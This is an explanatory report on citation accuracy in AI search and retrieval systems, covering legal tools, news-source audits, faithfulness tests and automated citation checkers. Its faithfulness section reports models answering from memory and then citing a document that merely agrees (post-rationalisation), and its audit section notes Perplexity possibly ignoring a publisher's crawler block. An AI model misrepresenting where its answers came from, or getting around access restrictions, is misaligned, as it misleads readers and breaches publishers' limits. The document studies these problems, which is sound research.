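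Some of these errors would be hard to catch with an entailment check. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching a driver's car as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned the rule. A model judge given only the part of *Lopez* that describes the old rule might well accept the citation. Other errors need only basic legal knowledge to spot. One Westlaw answer included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible.

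The right answer can also change after a test. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. The graders marked this a hallucination because the cited article reported that the circuit's appeals court had struck down the relevant federal law. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 21 June 2024, less than three weeks after the date of the manuscript. The same answer would probably be correct today, but the version of the article the tool cited would still contradict it.

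A journal has since published the study, but the results describe tools from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers tested the first. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions, more than a third of which involved jurisdiction or changes in the law. The 17% to 33% range therefore doesn't estimate the tools' current error rates or their error rates in everyday legal work. Still, searching a database of genuine legal documents didn't prevent these tools from relying on the wrong ones.

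### Copies of news stories

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search engines could identify the original source of a news excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gives the results. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each search engine an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

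Researchers checked by hand whether each of the 1,600 responses gave the right article, publisher and URL. They labelled an answer "correct" if all three were right and "partially incorrect" if some were right and others wrong. They used separate labels for incomplete answers, completely wrong answers and cases where the search engine gave no information.

The search engines answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Many of Grok 3's failures involved pages that did not exist, as 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages.

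Some answers identified the right story but linked to a copy. Perplexity Pro cited copies that other sites had republished with permission for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy of another *Tribune* article. *USA Today* blocked the crawler that collects web pages for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article.

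These links to copies were wrong answers because the task was to find the original. If a reader only wants to check a quotation, an exact copy works as well. A copy is a weaker authority when the original publisher has since corrected the story, because the copy may not include the correction. An unofficial copy may also differ from the original in ways the reader can't see.

The excerpt task is unusual, and the researchers ran each query only once. For a more recent audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) asked models about 140 Canadian news articles. About 52% of the responses linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When an article was behind a paywall, the models often found a free report of the same story from another outlet. That report may be just as good, but if it relies on the paywalled article, the two aren't independent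 sources.

### Satire, press releases and old articles

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant problem with sourcing in 31%.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problems |
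| --- | --- |
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would be about 18%. Some of Gemini's problems may have come from the prompt's instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini often attributed claims to the broadcaster without linking to it, and 42% of its responses had no direct link to any source. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction, so its rate of sourcing problems could be lower in normal use.

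The sourcing category combines missing links, unsupported claims and unsuitable sources, so the study has no separate rate for the wrong authority. Its examples show several ways this happens:

- Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news.
- Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006.
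- For a question about Nvidia's reputation, half of Gemini's sources were from Nvidia itself.
- ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech site that the country's military intelligence service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation.

The vaccine example shows how outdated medical information can pass a support check. The article did report a trial in Oxford, so a judge that ignored dates would accept the claim, but one that compared the article's date with "is underway" should reject it. If a claim repeats a dose recommended in a superseded guideline, however, its wording may not show that it is out of date, so the checker has to look for a newer guideline.

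A source can also suit one claim but not another. The EBU and BBC accept the Kremlin's website as a source for the Russian government's official position. But when Gemini relied on the Kremlin and a Russian embassy to explain how long Vladimir Putin had been president, it left out the constitutional changes that had let him stay in office.

The share of answers to the BBC's own questions with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. Both samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the first round used paid versions of some assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures in July 2026, though they are older than many of the models now in use.

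In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that chatbots were still serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Ordinary search isn't necessarily safer. Huo reports that in the NPR and NewsGuard test of foreign propaganda, chatbots were better than search engines at not spreading falsehoods uncritically.

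### When two sources disagree

Newer chatbots answer most news questions correctly, often without citing the original article. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published within about the previous day. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% correctly and GPT-5 85.0%, but Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, so the missing citations may reflect compliance with its rules more than weak search. On questions from a separate day, accuracy was about 16 points lower when the chatbots weren't given answer options.

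Suzgun and colleagues attribute 38.8% of the chatbots' 1,497 errors to retrieval failure and 32.7% to "source divergence", where the chatbot finds a source on the right topic that gives different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping reports put them at 10% to 12%. The chatbot answered from the English reports and got the question wrong.

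The answer key came from the BBC article, so 7% counted as correct even if the other figure is more accurate. In another question, the BBC gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, or about 4,023 km. The standard figure is 4,096 km, and a chatbot that used it chose the wrong option. The 32.7% therefore includes some cases where the chatbot may have used the better authority. It would be fairer to count these as errors only if the question had asked for the BBC's figure.

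The chatbots did worst in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions. The test itself may explain some of that preference, because all the queries came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages.

### What an outside audit can show

An outside auditor can grade the answer and open its citations, but finding which stage failed is harder because companies disclose only part of how their tools produce answers. The legal tools list the documents they retrieved but not the passages they gave the model. When asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI cited a case about tax court deadlines. Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had received an excerpt without the key information (a retrieval failure) or had ignored that information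 (a reasoning failure).

Hidden checks are even harder to assess. LexisNexis describes at least five "checkpoints" for every prompt, but an auditor can't see whether any of them tests if a case is still good law. Westlaw sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw adds citations after writing an answer and leaves out any case that its citator has flagged. If so, the check removes the citation but not the false claim, and the lawyer has no link to follow.

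The Tow Center found that Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, even though the publisher blocks Perplexity's crawler. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the text quoted on other sites.

Auditors can learn more by changing the conditions of a test. Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, and accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. This shows that the chatbots depend heavily on search, but not why a particular answer was wrong. To find out why, the researchers had three language models classify each error, but all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Retrieval and reasoning are also hard to separate here, because the chatbot writes its own search queries and chooses which results to use.

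To check a single error, an auditor can run a rough version of the substitution test by pasting the missing document into the question. If Lexis+ AI gave the right abortion standard after the auditor pasted in the 2022 decision, the model probably hadn't received the decision or had overlooked it the first time. Pasting the decision also signals which case matters, so a corrected answer doesn't rule out a reasoning failure in the original run.

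## Whether the answer came from the cited source

Suppose two models both write "A coup took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" and cite document 4, which gives that date. The first model took the date from document 4. The second learned it in training, then cited document 4 because the date appears there. Both answers are true and document 4 supports both, so a reader can't tell from the answers which model took the date from the document.

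If the publisher of a guideline lowers a drug's maximum dose, a model that takes its answer from the guideline will give the new dose, while a model that answers from its training will repeat the old one, perhaps still citing the guideline. The model that answers from training will also be wrong whenever it learned something false, even if the right answer is in its context.

A model's memory is also a poor guide to whether a source has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models answered that 82% to 88% of the papers had not been retracted.

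Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, introduced the term citation faithfulness for what the second model lacks. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model retrieved the cited document.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document causally influenced the claim.

The second model's citation fails only the third condition. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, meaning that the model answers from parametric memory and then cites a document that agrees with its answer.

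The researchers derive two tests from the definition of a faithful citation but ran only the second. First, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer or how the model reaches it. Second, adding irrelevant text should not change which documents the model cites, provided the answer stays the same.

### Planting words in the wrong document

The experiment used one model, Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and was specially trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again.

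One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage along with two genuine sources.

The model cited 12% of the altered passages taken from unrelated questions, 55% of those the first answer had cited for something else, and 57% of those that were relevant but previously uncited. These figures exclude the roughly one third of cases where the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

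Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they say that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model may also have read Carl Weathers's name in the two genuine sources. The extra citation suggests that the model matches words when it cites, but doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

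The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), adds a check on the altered passages. When given only an altered passage it had cited, the model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably didn't contain enough information to answer the question. But the model usually didn't reproduce the phrase from the originally cited passages either, so its answers were unstable.

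Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B but allowed only one citation per sentence, so a document with a planted phrase could be cited only in place of the original source. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

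For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and in 3% on a dataset of web text. These rates are far below 57%, although the model, prompt and counting rules also differed. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding right answers, and these agents did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation. Once the words are in the passage, a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They didn't check by hand how often this explains the result.

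### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a version of the first test, using a method they call counterfactual value substitution:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages.
2. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. The program replaces that number throughout the passages with a false one.
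4. The model answers the same question again.

If the model gives the false number, its answer depended on the passages. If it gives the original number, which no longer appears in any passage, the answer came from memory. The researchers discarded the 19% to 24% of cases where the model gave neither number.

In one case, the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of the passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967 and the model repeated that date, so its answer was wrong but did come from the cited source.

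The main test used 800 factual questions and six open models. The table shows the share of answers that came from memory, grouped by how far the program moved the year.

| Model | 2–5 years | 18–40 years (default) | 120–200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | – | 1.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 6.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 8.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
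| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 15.7% | – |

The smallest model probably has a low rate because it has memorised few of the answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that, across 31 models, the larger ones relied on memorised facts more often, and that some small models scored near zero because they had not memorised the facts. But size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B's rate was almost twice that of Qwen2.5-7B.

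The four models above 1.5 billion parameters included a citation in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same rate as in their answers from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell which answers came from memory by checking for a citation.

The rate rises with the size of the change because an implausible date is easier to reject. Rejecting a passage that dates the iPhone to the nineteenth century is reasonable, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate, 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. The quality of the false evidence also seems to matter. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models answered from memory 47% of the time when researchers swapped names in a passage, with a 2024 study, in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

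The prompt matters too. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four.

An early version of the method roughly doubled some of the rates. It changed the number in the body of each passage but not in the title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the model the year 2016 after the text was changed to 2029. The researchers found the problem when human labels disagreed with the automatic ones. After they edited the titles too and excluded cases where the question contained the number, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 22.3% to 15.7%.

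In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number from the edited passages, disputed it and also gave the number it had learned in training. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, for example, its answer repeated the year but mentioned a possible error in the information. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. The researchers tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the rates for leading commercial models are unknown.

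Value substitution shows whether a model follows its memory or the passage when they conflict, but the two agreed before the edit. If either alone would have produced the answer, there may be no fact about which one it came from.

### Why an entailment check can't detect it

The two models in the Kinshasa example wrote the same claim and cited the same document. An entailment check uses only the claim and the document, so it must return the same result for both models, however accurate it is.

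Abbas and colleagues also measured how well different methods can tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Average score, six models |
| --- | --- |
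| Check whether any passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| Remove one passage at a time and measure the largest effect | 0.61 |
| Compare the whole sentence's probability with and without the passages | 0.67 |
| Compare the model's uncertainty about the disputed number with and without the passages | 0.79 |

The entailment score was indistinguishable from chance for every model. Three other entailment checkers did little better.

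Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models answering from memory and citing a passage that agrees with the answer. This happens in ordinary use, but in this test the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. A good checker should have detected that a passage giving 1866 doesn't support the answer 1037. The scores therefore also reflect weak checkers, and a stronger model judge might do well on the edited passages. It would still be unable to tell whether an ordinary answer came from the passage or from memory, because the two agree.

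### Comparing answers with and without the passages

The best method in the table runs the model with and without the passages and compares its uncertainty about the disputed number. If removing the passages makes little difference, the model had probably already learned the number in training.

But a model that can produce a number from memory may still take it from the passage. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims. When it was given edited passages, its answers followed them for 191 of these claims and came from memory for the other 29. A detector that flagged every claim whose number the model could already produce would be wrong 87% of the time.

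Whether flagging is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, and let missing an answer from memory cost *c* times as much as a false flag. Flagging helps only if

p × c > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false flag and a miss are equally bad, more than half of the flags have to be right for flagging to help. No model got more than 45% right, so flagging did more harm than good. If a miss is three times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to 25%. Flagging would then reduce the total harm from errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by no more than 7.4% for any other model. Treating a miss as worse seems more realistic, since a false flag only prompts someone to check a sound citation.

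A detector used in practice wouldn't be given the number to examine, and checking every number in the answer lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67. It would also need the model's token probabilities with and without the passages, which closed commercial models don't provide.

### Evidence from inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss found which parts of Llama-3.1-8B affected whether it cited a document. They ran the model with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) from one run to the other.

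The decision depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same thing, such as Uganda. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. A 20% amplification of the components that promote citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. That would make post-rationalisation easy. But they didn't map how the model produces the answer, so they can't show how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time.

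Internal activations may still support a better detector. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can use them to tell whether an answer came from context or memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), however, reports that its own method finds average differences between groups of texts but can't classify a single answer. Abbas and colleagues didn't test such methods.

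Another option is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models this in *Context or Knowledge*. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. Copying in the stored internal state from another run, with the same question and answer but a different type of document, changed the reply every time. The reply therefore depends on information stored while the model was answering, not simply on rereading the document.

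When the document gave Paris as the capital of France, the models named it as their source, but they also answered "Paris" when the document was irrelevant. The experiment therefore can't show whether they used the document or merely had it available, and the source they named may be wrong.

### Do readers need to know?

A reader who wants to confirm the date of a coup needs a reliable page that gives the date. It makes little difference whether the model retrieved that page before or after writing the answer. People also write from memory and look up references later. If the model's memory and the page are independent, their agreement is better evidence than the page alone.

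Saxena and colleagues found that citations added after drafting covered many claims with competitive accuracy. For a reader checking a single claim, it is probably enough that the cited source supports it, even if the answer didn't come from that source.

Checking whether the cited page supports the answer is less adequate when the retrieved documents disagree. A model that looks for a page to match an answer from memory may ignore another page that contradicts that answer. The citation would pass the check, but the reader wouldn't learn about the disagreement.

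Many readers also don't check citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in answers even when the citations were random, and trust was lower when people checked them. But random citations usually don't support the answer either, so this result is at least as good a reason to check whether the source supports the answer as to check whether the answer came from it.

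The people who run a system have a stronger reason to care about faithfulness, because they need to know whether correcting a document will correct the answers. They can find out by running value substitution on a sample of questions, with small, plausible changes, and don't need a detector for individual answers. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, argue that some uses, such as drafting legal documents, require both sources that confirm the text and sources that influenced it.

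Wallat and colleagues propose that a model cite "model memory" when it answers from memory. *CiteEval* (2025) similarly assigns the citation number 0 to parts of a statement that come from memory. A supporting document could appear beside such a label, so the reader would see both where the answer came from and what supports it. But the label would be only as reliable as the method that assigns it, and even the best method in Abbas and colleagues' comparison often treats information stored in a model's memory as information the model used to answer.

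## Why checks miss errors

An answer taken from its cited source is still wrong if the source is wrong. If document 4 in the Kinshasa example misdates the coup, a model judge will correctly label the copied date as supported by that document.

Every check compares two things, so it misses any error that leaves them in agreement. A support check compares a claim with the passage cited for it. An outside check compares a claim with an independent authority, such as a second source or an official register. A step check compares a reasoning step with the steps before it.

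| Error | Support check | Outside check | Step check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document 4 has the wrong date and the model copies it | Misses it | Can catch it | Misses it |
| The date is right but the model cites document 3 | Can catch it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The model states a false premise without a citation and reasons correctly from it | Has nothing to compare | Can catch it | Misses it |
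| The model puts the coup 34 years after 1960 instead of 44 | Can catch it | Can catch it if a source gives the interval | Can catch it |
| The model ignores a document that contradicts its answer | Misses it | Can catch it | Misses it |

Checking an answer against an outside source also fails when the source contains the same error. Checking the steps of an answer can miss even the kind of error it is meant to catch. For example, Madiraju's judges passed most worked solutions that had a step deleted.

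In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a support check reveals little about correctness. They ran a support checker on 843 biomedical questions, each labelled by whether the study's conclusion was yes or no. The checker's verdicts agreed with the labels barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.02 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They expected this because the checker tests whether a source supports an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

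A model judge with no source in its context relies on its parametric memory to decide whether a claim is true. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models on 4,618 standard definitions, each in a correct and a falsified version. Most of the models caught most of the falsified definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, often accepting a falsified definition even after noticing a problem with it. A high catch rate is therefore little evidence of a judge's reliability unless we also know how often it rejects true claims.

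### What a check lets through

The system in the earlier worked example answers 65 of 100 questions correctly. If a checker catches 60% of the 35 wrong answers and wrongly blocks 10% of the right ones, it blocks 21 wrong answers and 6.5 right ones. Of the 72.5 answers it releases, 14 are wrong, so the share of wrong answers that readers see falls from 35% to 19%.

Suppose that 10 of the 35 wrong answers accurately repeat false sources, and that the checker tests only whether the cited source supports the answer. It can then catch only 60% of the other 25 wrong answers, which is 15. It releases 78.5 answers, of which 20 (25%) are wrong. Even a perfect support checker, which caught all 25 and blocked no right answers, would release 75 answers, of which 10 (13%) were wrong. Reducing the error rate further would require comparing answers or their sources with other evidence.

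In general, if *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers the checker catches and *b* the share of right answers it blocks, then

wrong share of released answers = w(1 − c) / [ w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − b) ]

False alarms withhold right answers, which also raises the error rate among the answers that are released. If the checker in the first case blocked 40% of the right answers instead of 10%, 14 of the 53 released answers (26%) would be wrong.

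When errors are rare, most of a checker's alarms can be false. If 3 answers in 100 are wrong, a checker that blocks 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would block an average of 1.8 wrong answers and 9.7 right ones, so 84% of its alarms would be false.

### How accurate support checkers are

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 checkers on questions built from a database of linked facts. ChatGPT turned the facts into short citations. To create bad citations, the researchers deleted a fact the answer needed, swapped in a different answer, or substituted unrelated facts. The checkers had to label each case as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant.

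With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 labelled 75% of cases correctly when one citation was enough, but only 47% to 56% when the answer depended on several. This result is the source of the claim that such checkers fall to about 50% accuracy in complex cases. With four possible labels, 50% is still about twice what random guessing would score. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell less, from 68% to between 61% and 66%.

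Checkers had the most trouble with citations that support only part of a claim. For example, one answer says Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation lists Ledger in the cast without naming his character. Checkers often labeled such citations as supportive. In a set of 200 partially supported answers, human annotators rated 58% of the individual facts as supported by the citations, while GPT-4 rated 84% as supported.

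Training on the benchmark raised most checkers above 90%, but the gain didn't carry over well to other data. Vicuna-13B, for example, scored 93% on the benchmark after training but 38% on 215 hand-labelled answers from another dataset. These models are old, but *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) found the same problem with eight automatic scorers. It measured how often each scorer ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one. The scorer that did best on short claims ranked them correctly 90% of the time, but on one set of long answers it managed 53%, which is close to chance. When the scorer with the best average on three datasets was used on a fourth, it scored on average 17 percentage points below the best scorer for that dataset.

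Using Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge avoided the collapse. Its scores ranged from 73% to 92%, but it cost about 100 times as much, and 15% of the sampled items had no usable score.

Newer judges seem to err mainly by being too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics. One edit changed the Taylor series from an infinite sum to a finite one and left the link to a calculus textbook in place. Eight judges rejected most of the altered claims, from about 86% of the subtlest edits to nearly 100% of the negations, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. A judge's price didn't predict its accuracy, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

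The actual false-alarm rate may be lower or higher, because the labels are doubtful. The researchers left about 40% of the claims unedited, yet only 18% of the citations are labeled as supportive in the final data. Either many unedited claims had poor sources or the labels are too strict. Six models proposed the labels and one person reviewed them, so if all six models were too strict, the reviewer could easily have missed it.

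Judge errors matter for the support rates of 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues reported for frontier models, because Leung, Lumer and colleagues built on Onweller's scoring method. If 80% of a model's citations are good, and the judge rejects 30% of the good ones and accepts 5% of the bad ones, the measured support rate will be 57%.

### The same citations under different checkers

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same answers from systems that summarise scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another classified it as supported 60% to 80% of the time.

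They also compared the checkers with human labels on 208 claim-passage pairs. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying each checker's rates to the 100 answers above, assuming that every wrong answer is unsupported and every right one is supported.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims rejected | Right answers released, of 65 | Wrong share of released answers |
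| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% | 58.5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 29.9 | 9% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% | 19.5 | 7% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% | 16.3 | 6% |

The strict checkers release fewer errors mostly because they release very few claims. Much of the difference in the table comes from where each checker sets its threshold. At the same catch rate, the three checkers that give a continuous score separated good claims from bad ones about equally well.

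A team can set the threshold itself by using citations that people have already labelled. Goo and colleagues take *n* citations known to be unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and flag any new citation that scores no higher than the *k*-th:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the share of bad citations the team is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α at 10%, *k* is 90. On average, the rule then catches at least 90% of bad citations, if the new ones resemble the examples.

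That condition is hard to meet. The researchers set the threshold using passages from the right paper that didn't contain the answer, which are fairly easy to reject. On harder cases, where people had judged that a passage didn't support the claim, the threshold meant to catch 90% of bad citations caught only 37%. If the checker also blocked 10% of right answers, 27% of a team's released answers would be wrong when it expected 6%. Setting the threshold on harder examples restores the guarantee but flags more good citations.

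Results also depend on how much of a source the checker reads. Goo and colleagues warn that keeping only a fixed-length opening of each passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold.

### When people disagree

Checkers are usually measured against human labels, which also vary. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a model judge agreed with human assessors 69% of the time on whether citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether a citation was relevant to it. The judge was usually more lenient than the assessors. Leung, Lumer and colleagues found the opposite, so model judges aren't generally stricter than people.

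The same work reports that experts agreed only 55% of the time, but this figure is about which whole report they preferred. It also treats cases where one expert called a tie and another preferred one report as full disagreements. Giving those cases half credit raises agreement to 83%.

Reviewers can disagree even about whether a reference is real. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers sorted 157 citations into categories such as verifiable, fabricated and too vague to trace, and agreed on 81% of them.

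Some judges do match people well. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched human citation scores exactly on 81% of 200 statements, with a kappa of 0.71. The annotators were the researchers themselves, although they didn't know which model or setting had produced each statement.

### GraphRail and right answers with flawed steps

A check of the final answer can pass a run that contained a flawed step. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) examined 500 runs of the search agent Search-R1 on each of three multi-hop datasets. Among the runs that ended in a correct answer, 20% on HotpotQA, 55% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 44% on MuSiQue had at least one flawed step. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 30% of the correct answers involved a claim drawn from an irrelevant document, and 22% involved a claim with no evidence.

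"Flawed" here includes steps that are true but lack evidence. For example, a model might correctly recall the capital of the DR Congo without finding a document that names it. The MuSiQue figure is also based on only 56 correct answers.

Jeon and colleagues built GraphRail to detect such steps. A language model first converts the question, the retrieved documents and the reasoning into triples, such as (DR Congo, capital, Kinshasa). In the question's triples, a placeholder stands for whatever is unknown. A program then compares the three sets by measuring how similar their entities and relations are. It accepts a match only if every part of the triple is similar enough, so a perfect match on "Kinshasa" can't compensate for the wrong relation.

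The comparison covers three relations. Question with document shows whether the search found the needed evidence, question with reasoning whether the model addressed the requirement, and reasoning with document whether the two give the same value. Together they produce one of six labels for each requirement. For the date of the coup, the labels would work like this:

| Label | Retrieved documents | Reasoning |
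| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | Give 28 March 2004 | Gives 28 March 2004 |
| Conflict | Give 28 March 2004 | Gives 1960 |
| Unsupported | Give no date | Gives 1960 |
| Unused | Give 28 March 2004 | Doesn't address the date |
| Open | Give no date | Addresses the date without giving one |
| Missing | Give no date | Doesn't address the date |

GraphRail marks a finished run as erroneous if any step contains an unsupported or conflicting claim, or if a requirement is still missing at the end. A step can rely only on documents retrieved before it. GraphRail doesn't need the correct answer, but it assumes the documents are true, so a date copied from document 4 counts as grounded even if that document is false.

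On HotpotQA, the version with a 4-billion-parameter model caught 96% of the flawed Search-R1 runs. GPT-4.1-mini, used as an ordinary judge, caught 56%. But only 58% of the runs that GraphRail flagged were really flawed, compared with 83% for GPT-4.1-mini. Since 274 of the 500 runs were flawed, these rates imply the following counts:

| | Flawed runs caught, of 274 | Sound runs flagged, of 226 | Flawed runs among those passed |
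| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRail (4B) | 263 | 190 | 11 of 47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 154 | 32 | 120 of 314 |

Jeon and colleagues rank the checkers by F6, a score that gives far more weight to catching flawed runs than to avoiding false alarms. GraphRail comes first in every comparison, but it also flagged 84% of the sound runs. A checker that flagged every run would score 97.8 on HotpotQA, above GraphRail's 94.3, and would also beat GraphRail on the other two datasets. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that GraphRail can distinguish sound runs from flawed ones.

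GraphRail's labels are more useful as feedback during a run. When Search-R1 received feedback after each step on which requirements lacked evidence or which claims to reconsider, its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 38.8% to 46.4%. But an agent built on the ReAct method got slightly worse on two of the three datasets. A false alarm here may only cause an unnecessary search, which would explain how a checker with so many false alarms can still help.

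### A narrower question is easier to check

In September 2026, Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* reported much better results for a check of medical references. It covers a medRxiv preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

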